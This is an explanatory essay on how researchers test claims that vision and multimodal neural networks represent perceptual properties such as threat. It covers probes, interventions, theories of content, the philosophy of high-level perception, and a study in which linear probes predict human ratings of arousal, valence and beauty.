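# How to attribute perceptual content to vision and multimodal neural networks

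## What is being attributed, and to which part of the model

A vision network is a program that turns an image into numbers, and those numbers into a label, a caption or an answer to a question. Researchers often say that such a network sees a dog or recognises a frown. To attribute perceptual content to the network is to take such descriptions literally enough to test them. It means claiming that some state inside the network represents the scene as being a certain way. The state is accurate if the scene is that way and inaccurate otherwise.

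A photograph of a man holding a kitchen knife has low-level properties, such as the grey of the blade and the straight line of its edge. Low-level properties are those of colour, edge, texture, shape, position and, in video, motion. High-level properties are all the others, such as being a knife, being a kitchen or being sad. Some high-level properties are evaluative, meaning that they involve being good or bad in some respect, as being beautiful, wrong or threatening does. The claim that a model perceives the man as threatening is therefore evaluative, which makes it awkward to check. Anyone can confirm that the object is a knife, but whether the man is threatening depends on what he is doing with it, and the usual standard is what people judge when they look at him.

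The contrast between low-level and high-level properties comes from a debate about human vision. *The experience of high level properties*, an entry in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, presents it as a debate about whether people consciously see only colour, shape, illumination and motion, or also kinds and causation. For neural networks, the question here is the narrower one of which internal states represent what. A network could represent a knife even if no one has settled whether there is anything it is like to be that network.

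### From pixels to vectors

A vision encoder is the network that turns an image into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. One widely used design is the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It first cuts the image into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The encoder multiplies those values by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch, then adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position in the image.

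The patch vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention updates each patch's vector with a weighted sum of information from all the patches, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. After a few layers, the vector for a patch of blade can depend on the hand, the face and the chopping board. The versions that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe range from 12 layers with vectors of 768 numbers to 32 layers with vectors of 1,280. An extra vector that belongs to no patch passes through the same layers, and its final state serves as the representation of the whole image.

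An activation is the number or vector that a unit or layer produces for a given input. The learned weights stay the same from one image to the next, while the activations change. Suppose a layer had only three units. For the man with the knife it produces (2, 1, 3). For the same man in the same kitchen with a wooden spoon, it produces (2, 1, 0.5). A direction is a vector in this three-number space along which, someone claims, a property varies. Let the direction be d = (0, 0.6, 0.8). To find how far an activation lies along d, multiply the matching numbers and add:

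- knife: 0 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0
- spoon: 0 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0

If photographs with knives generally score high on d and photographs without them score low, d is a candidate for the direction that corresponds to the presence of a knife. A single unit is the special case in which the direction has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere.

Researchers usually find such a direction by training a probe, a simple model that predicts a labelled property from a network's activations. They record the network's activations on labelled photographs, then adjust the probe's numbers without changing the network. A probe that adds up the values as above and outputs "knife" whenever the total exceeds 2 would classify both toy photographs correctly. The same method works just as well with "threatening" as the label, but if most of the threatening men in the training set hold knives,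 the probe may be detecting knives instead of threat.

### How CLIP learns from captions

The information in an encoder's vectors depends on its training. Many earlier systems learned to sort images into a fixed list of categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP, which learned from captions instead. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The team collected 400 million image–text pairs from the internet by looking for text that contained one of 500,000 search queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query.

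Training proceeds in batches. For a batch of N pairs, the encoders produce N image vectors and N text vectors, and the program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. Write s<sub>ij</sub> for the similarity of image i and text j, multiplied by a learned scaling factor. The quantity that training drives down is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

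The left-hand term is small when each image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the right-hand term is small when each caption is closer to its own image than to the other images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step compared the true pairings with more than a billion false ones.

To classify a new image with CLIP, a user writes some names or descriptions, and the program picks the one whose text vector is closest to the image vector. For the photograph, the user might supply "a threatening man" and "a man cooking dinner". The program will pick one of these, whatever else the image vector carries. The result also reflects how people write captions. They may use "threatening" when a picture comes from a crime film and seldom mention that somebody making soup is not threatening.

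### How a language model gets the image

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, describe the usual arrangement of a vision encoder, a small connector and a language model. The language model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. The connector converts the encoder's output into vectors of the same length.

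*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes the connector in LLaVA, an early open model of this type, as a single learned matrix that multiplied the vectors from a CLIP image encoder. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896 × 896 pixel image into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, producing 4,096 vectors. The model averages neighbouring vectors until 256 remain, and the connector projects those to the language model's width. The language model then handles image vectors much as it handles words. In Qwen 2.5 VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors sit in the input like the vector of any other token. During training, however, a model of this kind is scored only on predicting text, not on predicting the image vectors, as *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains. Visual detail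 therefore presumably survives in the later layers to the extent that it helps with text.

The order of the input affects what researchers can conclude from a model's activations. The image normally comes before the question, and tokens in these language models cannot attend to later ones, so the activations at the image positions are the same whether the user goes on to ask "Is this man threatening?" or "What colour is his shirt?" If a researcher can read threat from those positions, that information did not come from the question. At the position where the model begins its answer, it could have, because the model has already processed the word "threatening". The image activations can also depend on text if the text comes before the image. Liu and colleagues found that placing a relevant description there changed the image activations and slightly improved what they could extract from them.

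So "the model represents him as threatening" is incomplete until it names a part of the model, because the parts can differ a good deal. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared image vectors before and after the connector and found that their sets of nearest neighbours diverged by 40 to 60 per cent, so images that the encoder placed close together often did not stay close. The language model can also make up for a weak encoder, as *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) showed. In the knife example, the encoder might represent a man, a hand and a blade but nothing about danger, while the language model, trained on a great deal of text about knives, supplies the threat. Someone could call that a judgement about the scene rather than a perception of it, though where that line falls is disputed.

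### Content and vehicle

*What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends that AI researchers borrow cognitive science's distinction between a representation's content and its vehicle. The content is what the representation represents, for instance that there is a knife in the man's hand. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content, such as a neuron's activation or a direction in activation space. On a map, the ink lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. In the toy layer, the vehicle is the activation's position along d.

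Interpretability researchers tend to use the word "feature" both for items inside a network and for aspects of the world. The post collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues write that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of items inside a network, but they also mention neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues give the colour red as an example of a feature and also describe features as directions. Context usually makes the meaning clear, but "the model has a threat feature" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model represents people as threatening, or only that someone has found a direction whose values go up with people's ratings of threat. That correlation would not settle what the direction represents, which might be the presence of a blade, a raised arm or the lighting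 of a crime film.

The choice of content matters because it determines whether a state is in error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* treats contents as accuracy conditions, the conditions under which an experience would be accurate, and the same idea applies to a network's states. Suppose the man is slicing onions for his children and the activation is still high along the supposed threat direction. The state is inaccurate if its content is "this man is threatening", but accurate if its content is "there is a knife", in which case the researcher has mislabelled it.

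We cannot choose between those descriptions using statistics alone. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, illustrate this with electrical outlets that look like faces. A brain state that responds to both faces and these outlets carries reliable information about "a face or a face-like object", and under that description it never errs. It counts as mistaken about the outlet only if we also assume something about what the state is for or how the rest of the system uses it. Philosophers disagree about what else gives a state its content, and even about whether an account of representation must allow for error. Harding (2023) proposed that requirement, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out.

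### Four claims that "the model sees X" can make

Baker and colleagues also separate several things that people mean when they call an internal state a representation: it carries information, the information is relevant to a task, its format is one that later processing could use, and later processing does use it. For a vision model, it helps to add the image to the start of this list and the model's words to the end.

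| Claim | In the case of the photograph | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| The image contains information about X | The picture alone gives some basis for telling whether the man is threatening | Human ratings of the picture; a classifier of any complexity that works from the pixels |
| X can be read from the activations | A simple model can separate threatening from unthreatening people by the activations of a named layer | A probe, scored on new images |
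| The model uses X | Changing the activations that carry threat changes what the model goes on to compute or answer | An intervention |
| The model says X | The model writes that the man looks threatening, or gives him a high rating | A behavioural test: questions, ratings, altered images |

Something can carry information about a property without representing it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) observes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nobody thinks the tree represents its age. The pixels of the photograph likewise contain enough information to identify a knife, but in a form that almost nothing can use directly. Baker and colleagues use the retina as the standard biological example. Its signals contain the identity of the object in view, but a simple decoder can extract it only after much further processing. Layers of processing rearrange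 the information in the input so that a property scattered over thousands of pixel values comes to vary along a single direction. They cannot add information about the scene that was missing from the input.

This is also why researchers keep probes simple. A complex enough decoder could identify the knife from the raw pixels, and its success would then have little to do with the network under study. So "readable" always means readable by a certain kind of decoder. With threat, a problem arises before the choice of decoder matters. If a photographer has cropped out the onions and the children, the picture may no longer show whether the scene is threatening. A probe that predicts people's ratings is then predicting an impression that people form from the same partial evidence.

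A model may not use all the information that can be read from its internal states. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) begin with a model that calls a red traffic light green. The model may never have encoded the red, or it may have encoded it and failed to use it, and the wrong answer looks the same either way. They estimate that most errors about colour, material and shape in two fairly small open models are failures of use. This estimate relies on probes, and *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) cautions that a probe can exploit information that the model does not successfully use in its own generation process, so a good probe score is weak evidence that the model has worked anything out.

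Evidence of use comes from changing something and observing the effect. Neuroscientists think the monkey brain region MT represents motion partly because interfering with it changes the animal's decisions about which way a field of dots is moving. In a network, one can similarly lower the activation along the supposed threat direction and see whether the answer about the man changes. Sometimes changing the stimulus is enough. Baker and colleagues cite studies in which frogs reportedly kept hunting when cardboard cutouts with a worm's general shape and movement replaced the worms, which suggests that prey detection relies on properties the cutouts and worms share. Swapping the knife for a spoon in the photograph similarly changes the stimulus, but it can't show which state inside the network made the difference.

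A model's answers are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can be independent of the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a test in which models could choose "unknown" as an answer. With the image removed, four of them, from the LLaVA, Gemma and Qwen families, practically never did. Such a model may well answer "yes" to "Is the man with the knife threatening?" because of the words in the question. What a model leaves unsaid is also unreliable evidence, because a developer could train a model to avoid unflattering remarks about strangers. That model might decline to call the man threatening while a state that represents threat still shaped the rest of its reply.

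## Stating a claim that evidence could refute

The sentence "the model perceives the man as threatening" can survive almost any experiment. If a researcher finds no trace of threat in one layer, it may be in another. If the model calls a harmless cook dangerous, a defender can reply that it was perceiving his knife. A testable version names a property, a vehicle and a condition of error:

> In the encoder's last layer, the activation's position along direction d represents whether the person in the picture is threatening. A high value for a person who is not threatening is an error.

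This claim is false if the values along d do not rise with threat in new photographs or if the rest of the model does not use them, whatever researchers find in other layers.

The word "threatening" still needs a definition. An actor who plays murderers may look threatening in his publicity photographs but be no danger to anyone. A high value for him is an error if the property is being likely to hurt somebody, but correct if it is looking threatening to most people. A researcher who uses people's ratings as labels is in practice studying how people look to others, and should say so.

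The condition of error is harder to justify. If the activation is high for the man slicing onions, we need a reason to call that a mistake about threat instead of a correct detection of a knife.

### Information and co-occurring properties

The least demanding answer is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. A state carries information about a property if knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the property. The usual measure is mutual information,

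$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y.

Suppose that, of 100 photographs, 50 show a threatening person, 50 show a knife, and 45 show both. A state is high when a photograph shows a knife and low otherwise. Without knowing the state, a guesser has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a photograph shows a threatening person. Of the photographs with a high value, 90 per cent show a threatening person, and of those with a low value, 10 per cent do, so knowing the state reduces the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits. The state therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about threat, although it responds only to knives.

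If a state represented whatever it carries the most information about, every state of an image encoder would represent patterns of pixels, and none would represent knives, even one that carries a full bit about knives. The encoder's output depends entirely on the pixels, so no property of the scene can tell us more about the state than the pixel values do. Baker and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and texture, and the correlations alone give no reason to prefer one of these.

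Information also does not explain error. In an example from Baker and colleagues, someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for an object on the right. The natural explanation is that the person's visual system misrepresents where things are. But the internal states carry as much information about location as before, since each real position still corresponds to its own state.

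Return to the photograph of the man with the knife, and suppose he is frowning and the kitchen is dim. In the toy layer he scored 3.0 along d with the knife and 1.0 with a wooden spoon. His frown and the lighting stayed the same, so d doesn't simply track frowning men in dim light. But taking away the knife also took away most of the threat. To separate those two, a researcher needs photographs in which the properties come apart. This is what an accurate state would do under each description:

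| Photograph | If it represents a threatening person | If it represents a knife | If it represents a frowning man in dim light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man frowning in a dim kitchen, lunging with a knife | high | high | high |
| Man smiling in a bright kitchen, slicing onions | low | high | low |
| Man frowning at a crossword by candlelight | low | low | high |
| Woman in sunshine, swinging a bottle at someone | high | low | low |

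Suppose the values are high, high, low and high. If the content is "threatening person", the state is wrong about the cook. If it is "knife", the state is wrong about the woman. If it is "threatening person or knife", the state is right every time. A researcher can always add awkward cases to the content until nothing counts as a mistake, but then no photograph could refute the claim.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains it with a brain state that dogs normally cause and that a horse occasionally causes in poor light. If causes fix content, it is unclear why the state should mean "dog" and be wrong about the horse. The paper also reports a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models allow more spurious correlations between activations and a target property. Finding a direction that correlates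 with threat in a layer with thousands of units is therefore weak evidence, unless the researcher checks how often such a match would occur by chance.

### What the state is for

A smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast has given a false alarm, even if toast sets it off far more often than fire does, because the alarm is for detecting fire. Teleosemantic theories apply the same reasoning to minds. They hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of helping the system respond to. Landau and Keren count both Ruth Millikan's theory and Fred Dretske's related, more information-based one among them. Information still matters in such a theory, and function determines which information is relevant to what a state represents.

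Theorists disagree about where to look for the function. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Karen Neander looked to the causes of a perceptual state, which has content if its function is to occur reliably in response to something in the surroundings. Millikan emphasizes the later processes that use the state. This difference could change which content we attribute to a vision model. Suppose visible blades reliably produce a certain activation, and a later part of the model uses it to determine whether to write a warning. An approach like Neander's might favour "knife" as the content, while one like Millikan's might favour "threat", since warnings are useful when somebody is in danger. Nicholas Shea requires internal items that stand in some exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation, and that interact in internal processes in the service of a task. In his account,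 learning can establish the relevant functions, as natural selection can.

Whether a neural network has functions of this kind is contested, partly because it did not evolve. The standard test case is Donald Davidson's Swampman, which Landau and Keren discuss. Lightning strikes a swamp and by accident produces an exact physical copy of a person. If content depends on evolutionary history, the copy's states have no content, though it behaves as the person would. Shea accepts that the copy would have no settled contents at first, but thinks it would begin to acquire them by acting and learning from the results. On that view, a trained network could have contents too. But if someone generated a network's weights at random and they happened to match those of a trained one, the random network might represent nothing, and no experiment on activations could tell the two apart. A researcher who relies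 on a theory of this kind therefore needs to know how the developers trained the model.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* compares training with natural selection. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss (a measure of the model's error), so a configuration of weights has the function of doing whatever it did to reduce the loss. In CLIP, that is matching images with their own captions. Suppose people caption the lunging man "threatening" and the cook "making soup". An encoder that gave the two photographs the same vector would sometimes match them with each other's captions, and training would push the vectors apart. But if every threatening person in the training data held a knife and nobody else did, a state for threat and a state for knives would reduce the loss equally.

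Fodor raised this objection against appeals to biological function long before anyone applied it to AI. As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains, if all and only flies are small dark flying things, then detecting flies and detecting small dark flying things look like the same function. Training can favor one description of a network's content over another only if the difference between them affected the loss on the training data.

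Other doubts remain even when the data separate the properties. The loss measures the whole model's output, so a direction in a middle layer may be a by-product of what training rewarded, as the sound of a heartbeat is a by-product of pumping. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* objects more generally that teleosemantics explains what a state represents in a system already organised to use such states, and assumes that organisation without explaining it. It is also unclear which training counts, because developers usually train a model on one objective and tune it on another, and users ask it to do things that neither objective covered. A caption-matching objective may also give a state the function of predicting the word "threatening" rather than of detecting threats. Some philosophers think that content about the world requires a task that involves the world, and that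 tuning can supply one.

Training history narrows the candidate contents of a state, and it is probably the best available reason for treating some outputs as errors. But it doesn't narrow them to one, and theories of content differ on how much of the remaining choice depends on how later processing uses the state.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into a set of experiments. The proposal concerns language models, but its setup is general enough to apply to vision. Harding divides the model at some layer into an upstream part that produces activations and a downstream part that turns them into an output, then stipulates a task and a measure of how good each output is. Stipulating the task avoids the argument about which function training gave the model, but any result then holds only for that task.

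Suppose a network is asked "Is anyone here threatening?" about a set of photographs. Harding sets three conditions for saying that its activations represent threat: they carry information about threat, the network uses that information to answer the question, and an activation could in principle misrepresent threat.

To show that activations carry information about a property, an experimenter trains a probe on them and scores it on photographs it has not seen. The score gives a lower bound on the amount of information. If half the photographs show a threatening person, the uncertainty about threat is 1 bit, and if the probe's average loss is 0.6 bits, the activations carry at least 0.4 bits about threat, ignoring sampling error. Harding points out that this is a fact about the whole set of activations. We can't infer anything about threat from a single value of 3.0 along d until we know what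 values the layer gives to other photographs.

To show that the model uses information about threat, the experimenter has to change an activation so that every plausible decoder for threat becomes less certain. Decoders for other properties, such as the knife, the frown and the lighting, should keep their predictions. The model's answers must then get worse in a way that fits the property. One of Harding's referees gave the example of a language model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" at a probability of 99 per cent and "are" at 1 per cent. If the experimenter has removed only the information about singular and plural, both should move towards 50 per cent. If the model now gives "was" 99 per cent, its performance has dropped, but evidently because the experimenter disturbed the tense. In the photograph task, the answer "yes" should move towards even odds. If the model started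 describing a different room instead, that would not be evidence that it had used information about threat.

To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter starts with a wrong answer, such as that a man slicing onions is threatening. The experimenter then moves the activation towards what decoders classify as "not threatening", again leaving the other properties unchanged. If the answer improves as expected, the activation had misrepresented the man. If it doesn't, the mistake probably arose somewhere else, perhaps in how the language model weighted the word "knife" in the question. A layer with no information about threat can't misrepresent it in this sense, because it gives later processing nothing to misinterpret.

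No real experiment meets these conditions exactly, because nobody can check every plausible decoder or every other property. Harding therefore treats the conditions as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees, and recommends probing for many properties because each extra probe takes little effort. The results still depend on which properties the experimenter thought of. If nobody trained a probe for raised arms, an intervention on "threat" might work entirely by changing the model's information about arms, without the experimenter noticing.

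Harding also separates two problems, either of which can occur without the other. Threat and knives may co-occur in the photographs, or the same activations may carry information about both. More varied photographs help with the first problem. For the second, the experimenter has to find a change that affects the information about one property but not the other. Sometimes no such change exists, and if the properties were also correlated in training, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activations represent. In that case, the evidence doesn't support "the model represents him as threatening" over "the model represents a knife", even if the probe was good.

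*Representation in large language models* accepts slightly different versions of the conditions on information and use, but objects to the condition on misrepresentation. Harding included that condition because errors in representation help explain failures. The paper responds with the example of a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with this map as with a perfect one, while someone who holds a perfect map upside down gets lost. So success and failure depend on how the system uses the representation as well as on its accuracy. The paper also objects to tying a representation to one task, since a map of Toronto should help explain journeys all over the city.

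The objection to relying on a single task seems right for claims about perception. If a state represents threat, changing it should affect the model's caption and its decision to warn somebody, as well as its answer to one question. We can leave open whether every representation must be capable of error, but experimenters have much less to test if a claim doesn't specify when the state would be wrong.

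### The view that networks don't represent

Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) reject this way of describing networks in *Rejecting Cognitivism*. They argue that it comes from a picture of the mind in which thinking is the manipulation of symbols that stand for things. The builder of a Turing machine decides what a 1 in a given cell means, but nobody assigns a meaning to a network's hidden activations, and the network does its task anyway. Engineers often reuse the activations for an image in another task and call them representations. Beckmann and colleagues consider these only "representations for the scientist". Each belongs to a single image rather than a general property, and no one can recover the image perfectly from it.

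This is a good argument against treating each hidden unit as a symbol with a fixed meaning, but Harding's conditions don't require that. They concern a pattern of activations across many images, so a general property can correspond to a direction in activation space even though each activation vector comes from a single image. A representation doesn't have to preserve everything either, just as a map of Toronto omits most of the city's details. The phrase "for the scientist" fits when a probe finds information that makes no difference to the rest of the model. It fits much less well if changing the state alters the model's answers in the way the state's supposed content predicts.

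*Representation in large language models* argues against a different sceptical view, that models look up memorised responses. One of its examples is Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. When researchers withheld a quarter of the game tree from training and then tested the model on ordinary games, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal. A stored list of positions and replies couldn't do that. But Beckmann and colleagues don't say that networks memorise, so the result is little evidence against their view.

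Their position may still be right about particular cases. Harding allows that we might be able to describe what a network computes and the numerical operations it performs, yet find nothing between those two levels of description that matches properties such as "noun" or "threatening". If careful tests keep failing to show that this model uses a representation of threat at that layer, the sensible conclusion is that it has none there, whatever the probe scores.

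### Seeing and judging in people

Even a state that meets all of Harding's conditions might be more like a judgement than a perception. Philosophers have argued about this distinction in people, and they call the opposing positions thin and rich views. On thin views, as Toribio describes them in *Visual experience*, we visually experience only low-level properties. On rich views, we can also visually experience some high-level properties, such as "being threatening". Thin views accept that a man can seem threatening, but hold that this seeming has no sensory character of its own.

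The best-known argument for the rich view is Susanna Siegel's method of phenomenal contrast. In her example, someone who has never seen a pine tree takes a job cutting down the pines in a mixed wood, and after some weeks can spot them immediately. Siegel assumes that the person's overall experience of looking at the wood has changed. She then argues that the visual part of the experience has changed, that this must be a change in what the visual experience represents, and that it now represents the property of being a pine tree.

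Critics dispute each step. The most common reply is that the trees look the same as before, but the cutter now judges, immediately after seeing them, that some are pines. Others say that the cutter has learned to attend to different parts of the tree, or now sees a general type of appearance that pines happen to have.

A researcher could run a similar comparison on a network by recording its activations before and after training on pines. The activations will differ, but the analogy with Siegel's argument is weak because she starts from a difference in what it is like to look at the wood, and we have no trustworthy reports of experience from a network. The rival explanations apply just as well to the network, which may have given more weight to needle texture, or learned a shape that pines share, without representing pines as such.

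The debate is also less directly relevant to networks than it first appears. Sacchi (2025), in *Against the Conceptualist Argument against Sensory Liberalism*, notes that most defenders of thin views accept that perceptual states can represent high-level properties, but deny that those properties contribute to how the experience feels. Proof that people never visually experience threat would therefore not show that an encoder can't represent it.

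Other evidence might settle where seeing stops if introspection can't. Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, argues that people do perceive some high-level properties, but warns that recognising something by sight isn't enough to show this. He says he can recognise a pipe wrench without seeing it as one, so he relies on several markers of perception, chiefly adaptation. After watching a waterfall, people see stationary rocks drift upwards, because prolonged exposure has made the visual system less sensitive to downward motion. After people stare at a yellow patch for half a minute, a grey area briefly looks blue to them. They also judge that it looks blue, but a change that began in judgement would have no obvious reason to fade within seconds, whereas fatigue in the colour system explains the fading.

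To test for adaptation to threat, we could check whether a neutral face briefly looks friendlier after someone has looked at menacing faces for a while, even when the faces differ enough in colour and shape that adaptation to those features could not explain the effect.

Block's other markers include:

- rivalry, in which an ambiguous picture such as a line drawing of a cube switches back and forth between two appearances
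- pop-out, in which an odd item stands out from a crowd without a search
- speed
- the perception of illusory contours, which are edges that viewers see where the picture has none

He admits that the case for each marker depends on the others, and says their agreement is the reason to trust them. Sacchi reports the view that such markers are neither necessary nor sufficient for perception. Toribio adds a different test, which is whether a state persists despite what the viewer knows. An optical illusion about the length of two lines persists after someone has measured them, whereas a sensible person gives up a perceptual judgement once they learn that it is false.

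### Which markers apply to a network

Block says that his evidence applies most clearly to actual creatures that perceive, and that he is less certain about robots. Most of his markers depend on features of animal nervous systems that a standard encoder lacks. Its weights stay fixed from one image to the next, and it usually processes each image separately, so images of a waterfall don't change how it processes a later image of rocks. Without this kind of adaptation, there is no reason to expect rivalry either, and the same ambiguous cube produces the same vector every time. Processing speed does not help identify perception, because every property of every image passes through the same number of layers. An engineer could add units whose responses weaken with repeated stimulation, and might then find aftereffects, but their absence from an ordinary encoder shows only that nobody added such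 units.

A vision-language model that receives several photographs in one prompt could show something similar. Its processing of later images can draw on earlier ones, so ten snarling faces might lower its threat rating for a neutral eleventh. But comparison can also shift people's judgements without any visual adaptation. For example, someone who has just read ten violent crime reports may find the next one mild.

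Tests of pop-out and illusory contours are easier to transfer to models. A researcher can measure whether a model's accuracy at finding one angry face in a crowd falls as the crowd grows, or whether units that respond to real edges also respond to an implied edge that isn't in the image. Success with illusory contours would be evidence about edges but little evidence about threat.

Resistance to knowledge is trivial in a typical vision-language model. If the prompt says that the knife is rubber and the man is an actor, the image encoder's output cannot change, because the encoder never receives the text. The persistence of an illusion in people is a discovery about how the mind works, but the encoder's resistance follows from the model's architecture and would hold even if the encoder produced random numbers.

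The same wiring makes it easy to mistake the boundary between encoder and language model for the one between seeing and judging. The boundary is still useful, because if threat can be read from the encoder's output, that information came from neither the question nor the language model's general knowledge of knives.

Still, an image encoder can contain something very like judgements. Captions record what people thought about a picture as well as what was in it, so if caption writers tend to call a certain kind of face threatening, training can build that opinion into the weights of CLIP's image encoder. Conversely, a language model that compensates for a weak encoder may be doing some of the visual processing.

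Philosophers also disagree about whether such a boundary should exist. In Block's view, a robot whose camera wrote directly into its cognitive representations would have states driven by sensory data but wouldn't perceive anything. A model that sent image patches straight into a single large network might be like this robot, or its early layers might count as perception, and there would be no separate encoder to examine. Berger and Rosenthal's *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts* defends an account on which perceiving a high-level property combines sensory qualities with the same kind of concepts that people use in thinking. If something similar held for a model, perceiving the man as threatening could require both the encoder and the language model.

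Researchers can establish where a state is located and which inputs can change it more easily than whether it counts as seeing. For example, they can test the claim that the encoder's last layer represents the man as threatening regardless of the accompanying text, without deciding whether the encoder sees the threat or judges it.

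## Testing whether a property can be read from the activations

If an encoder's last layer represents whether a man is threatening, its activations should contain that information in a usable form. The usual first test is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, as the toy direction d did for knives. When the labels are ratings, the probe predicts a number, such as the beauty rating people will give a picture.

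Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) ran an unusually large test of this kind in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*. They measured how well linear probes on the activations of 180 existing networks could predict people's feelings about photographs. They count 160 of these networks as purely perceptual, and none of the 160 had been trained to predict feelings.

### From ratings to a score

Conwell and colleagues started with ratings of OASIS, a set of 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. One group of 822 people had rated the pictures for arousal (how strongly a picture stirs them) and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is), and another 751 had rated beauty. The aim was to predict each picture's average rating. A second set, named after the psychologist Edward Vessel, has more than 500 pictures of art, faces, landscapes and buildings, rated only for beauty.

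An average is worth predicting only if a different group of raters would have produced much the same one. To check this, a researcher splits the raters at random into two halves, averages each half's ratings of every picture, and correlates the two sets of averages. Half the raters give noisier averages than all of them would, so the Spearman–Brown formula corrects the result upwards:

$$r_{\text{split}} = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}$$

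For arousal, Conwell and colleagues report a corrected value of 0.963, averaged over 10,000 random splits, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.93 between the halves. Individual raters agreed much less. A typical person's arousal ratings correlated at only 0.481 with the average of everyone else's. The halves still correlate highly because averaging over hundreds of raters largely cancels out individual differences.

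The next step is to choose a layer. Conwell and colleagues tried every layer of every network and kept the best one. Some layers produce too many numbers for a regression to handle easily, so the researchers compressed large layers to 5,830 numbers per image, using a random projection that roughly preserves the distances between images. Keeping the best of many layers makes the final score slightly too high if the same images are used to choose the layer and to score it. A stricter design would choose the layer on one set of images and score it on another.

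Write a<sub>i</sub> for the activation that image i produces and y<sub>i</sub> for its average rating. The probe predicts

$$\hat{y}_i = w \cdot a_i + b$$

and fitting it means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w \cdot a_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe "regularised" (in this form, ridge regression). With 5,830 weights and only 900 images, a probe without the penalty could match every training rating exactly, even if the ratings were random numbers. Conwell and colleagues set λ to 10,000 after trying a range of values on one network, AlexNet, which they left out of the main analysis.

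The probe has to be tested on images that played no part in the fitting. Here, the team fitted it to 899 pictures, predicted the rating of the remaining one, and repeated this for every picture. The correlation r(y, ŷ) between predicted and actual ratings is the raw score. They then divided its square by the square of the split-half reliability:

$$r^2_{\text{EVE}} = \frac{r(y,\hat{y})^2}{r_{\text{split}}^2}$$

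EVE stands for "explainable variance explained". For arousal, the average correlation was 0.688, so EVE is 0.688² ÷ 0.963² ≈ 0.51. On this measure, the average probe accounts for about half of the variation in arousal ratings that isn't noise.

The denominator is open to question. In standard measurement theory, the corrected reliability is already the share of the variance in the averages that isn't noise. A perfect predictor would then have a squared correlation of r<sub>split</sub>, and dividing that by r<sub>split</sub>² would give a score above 1. Dividing by r<sub>split</sub> instead changes little for arousal, where the reliability is 0.963 and the score falls from 0.51 to 0.49. It matters more for the Vessel pictures (reliability 0.862), whose average score would fall from 0.61 to about 0.52.

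### What the networks' activations predicted

The central results concern 72 networks trained to label objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories.

| Ratings | Average correlation | Split-half reliability | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal, OASIS | 0.688 | 0.963 | 0.51 |
| Valence, OASIS | 0.663 | 0.992 | 0.45 |
| Beauty, OASIS | 0.746 | 0.989 | 0.57 |
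| Beauty, Vessel | 0.671 | 0.862 | 0.61 |

The best purely perceptual network, a ConvNext trained on 14 million labelled images, averaged 0.73 over the four sets of ratings. Conwell and colleagues also found that, for beauty in OASIS, the average network's predictions were closer to the group average than 74 per cent of individual raters were. But they fitted the probe to group averages, while the raters gave their own opinions rather than guessing other people's. The comparison therefore gives a sense of scale but doesn't show whether networks or people are better judges of beauty.

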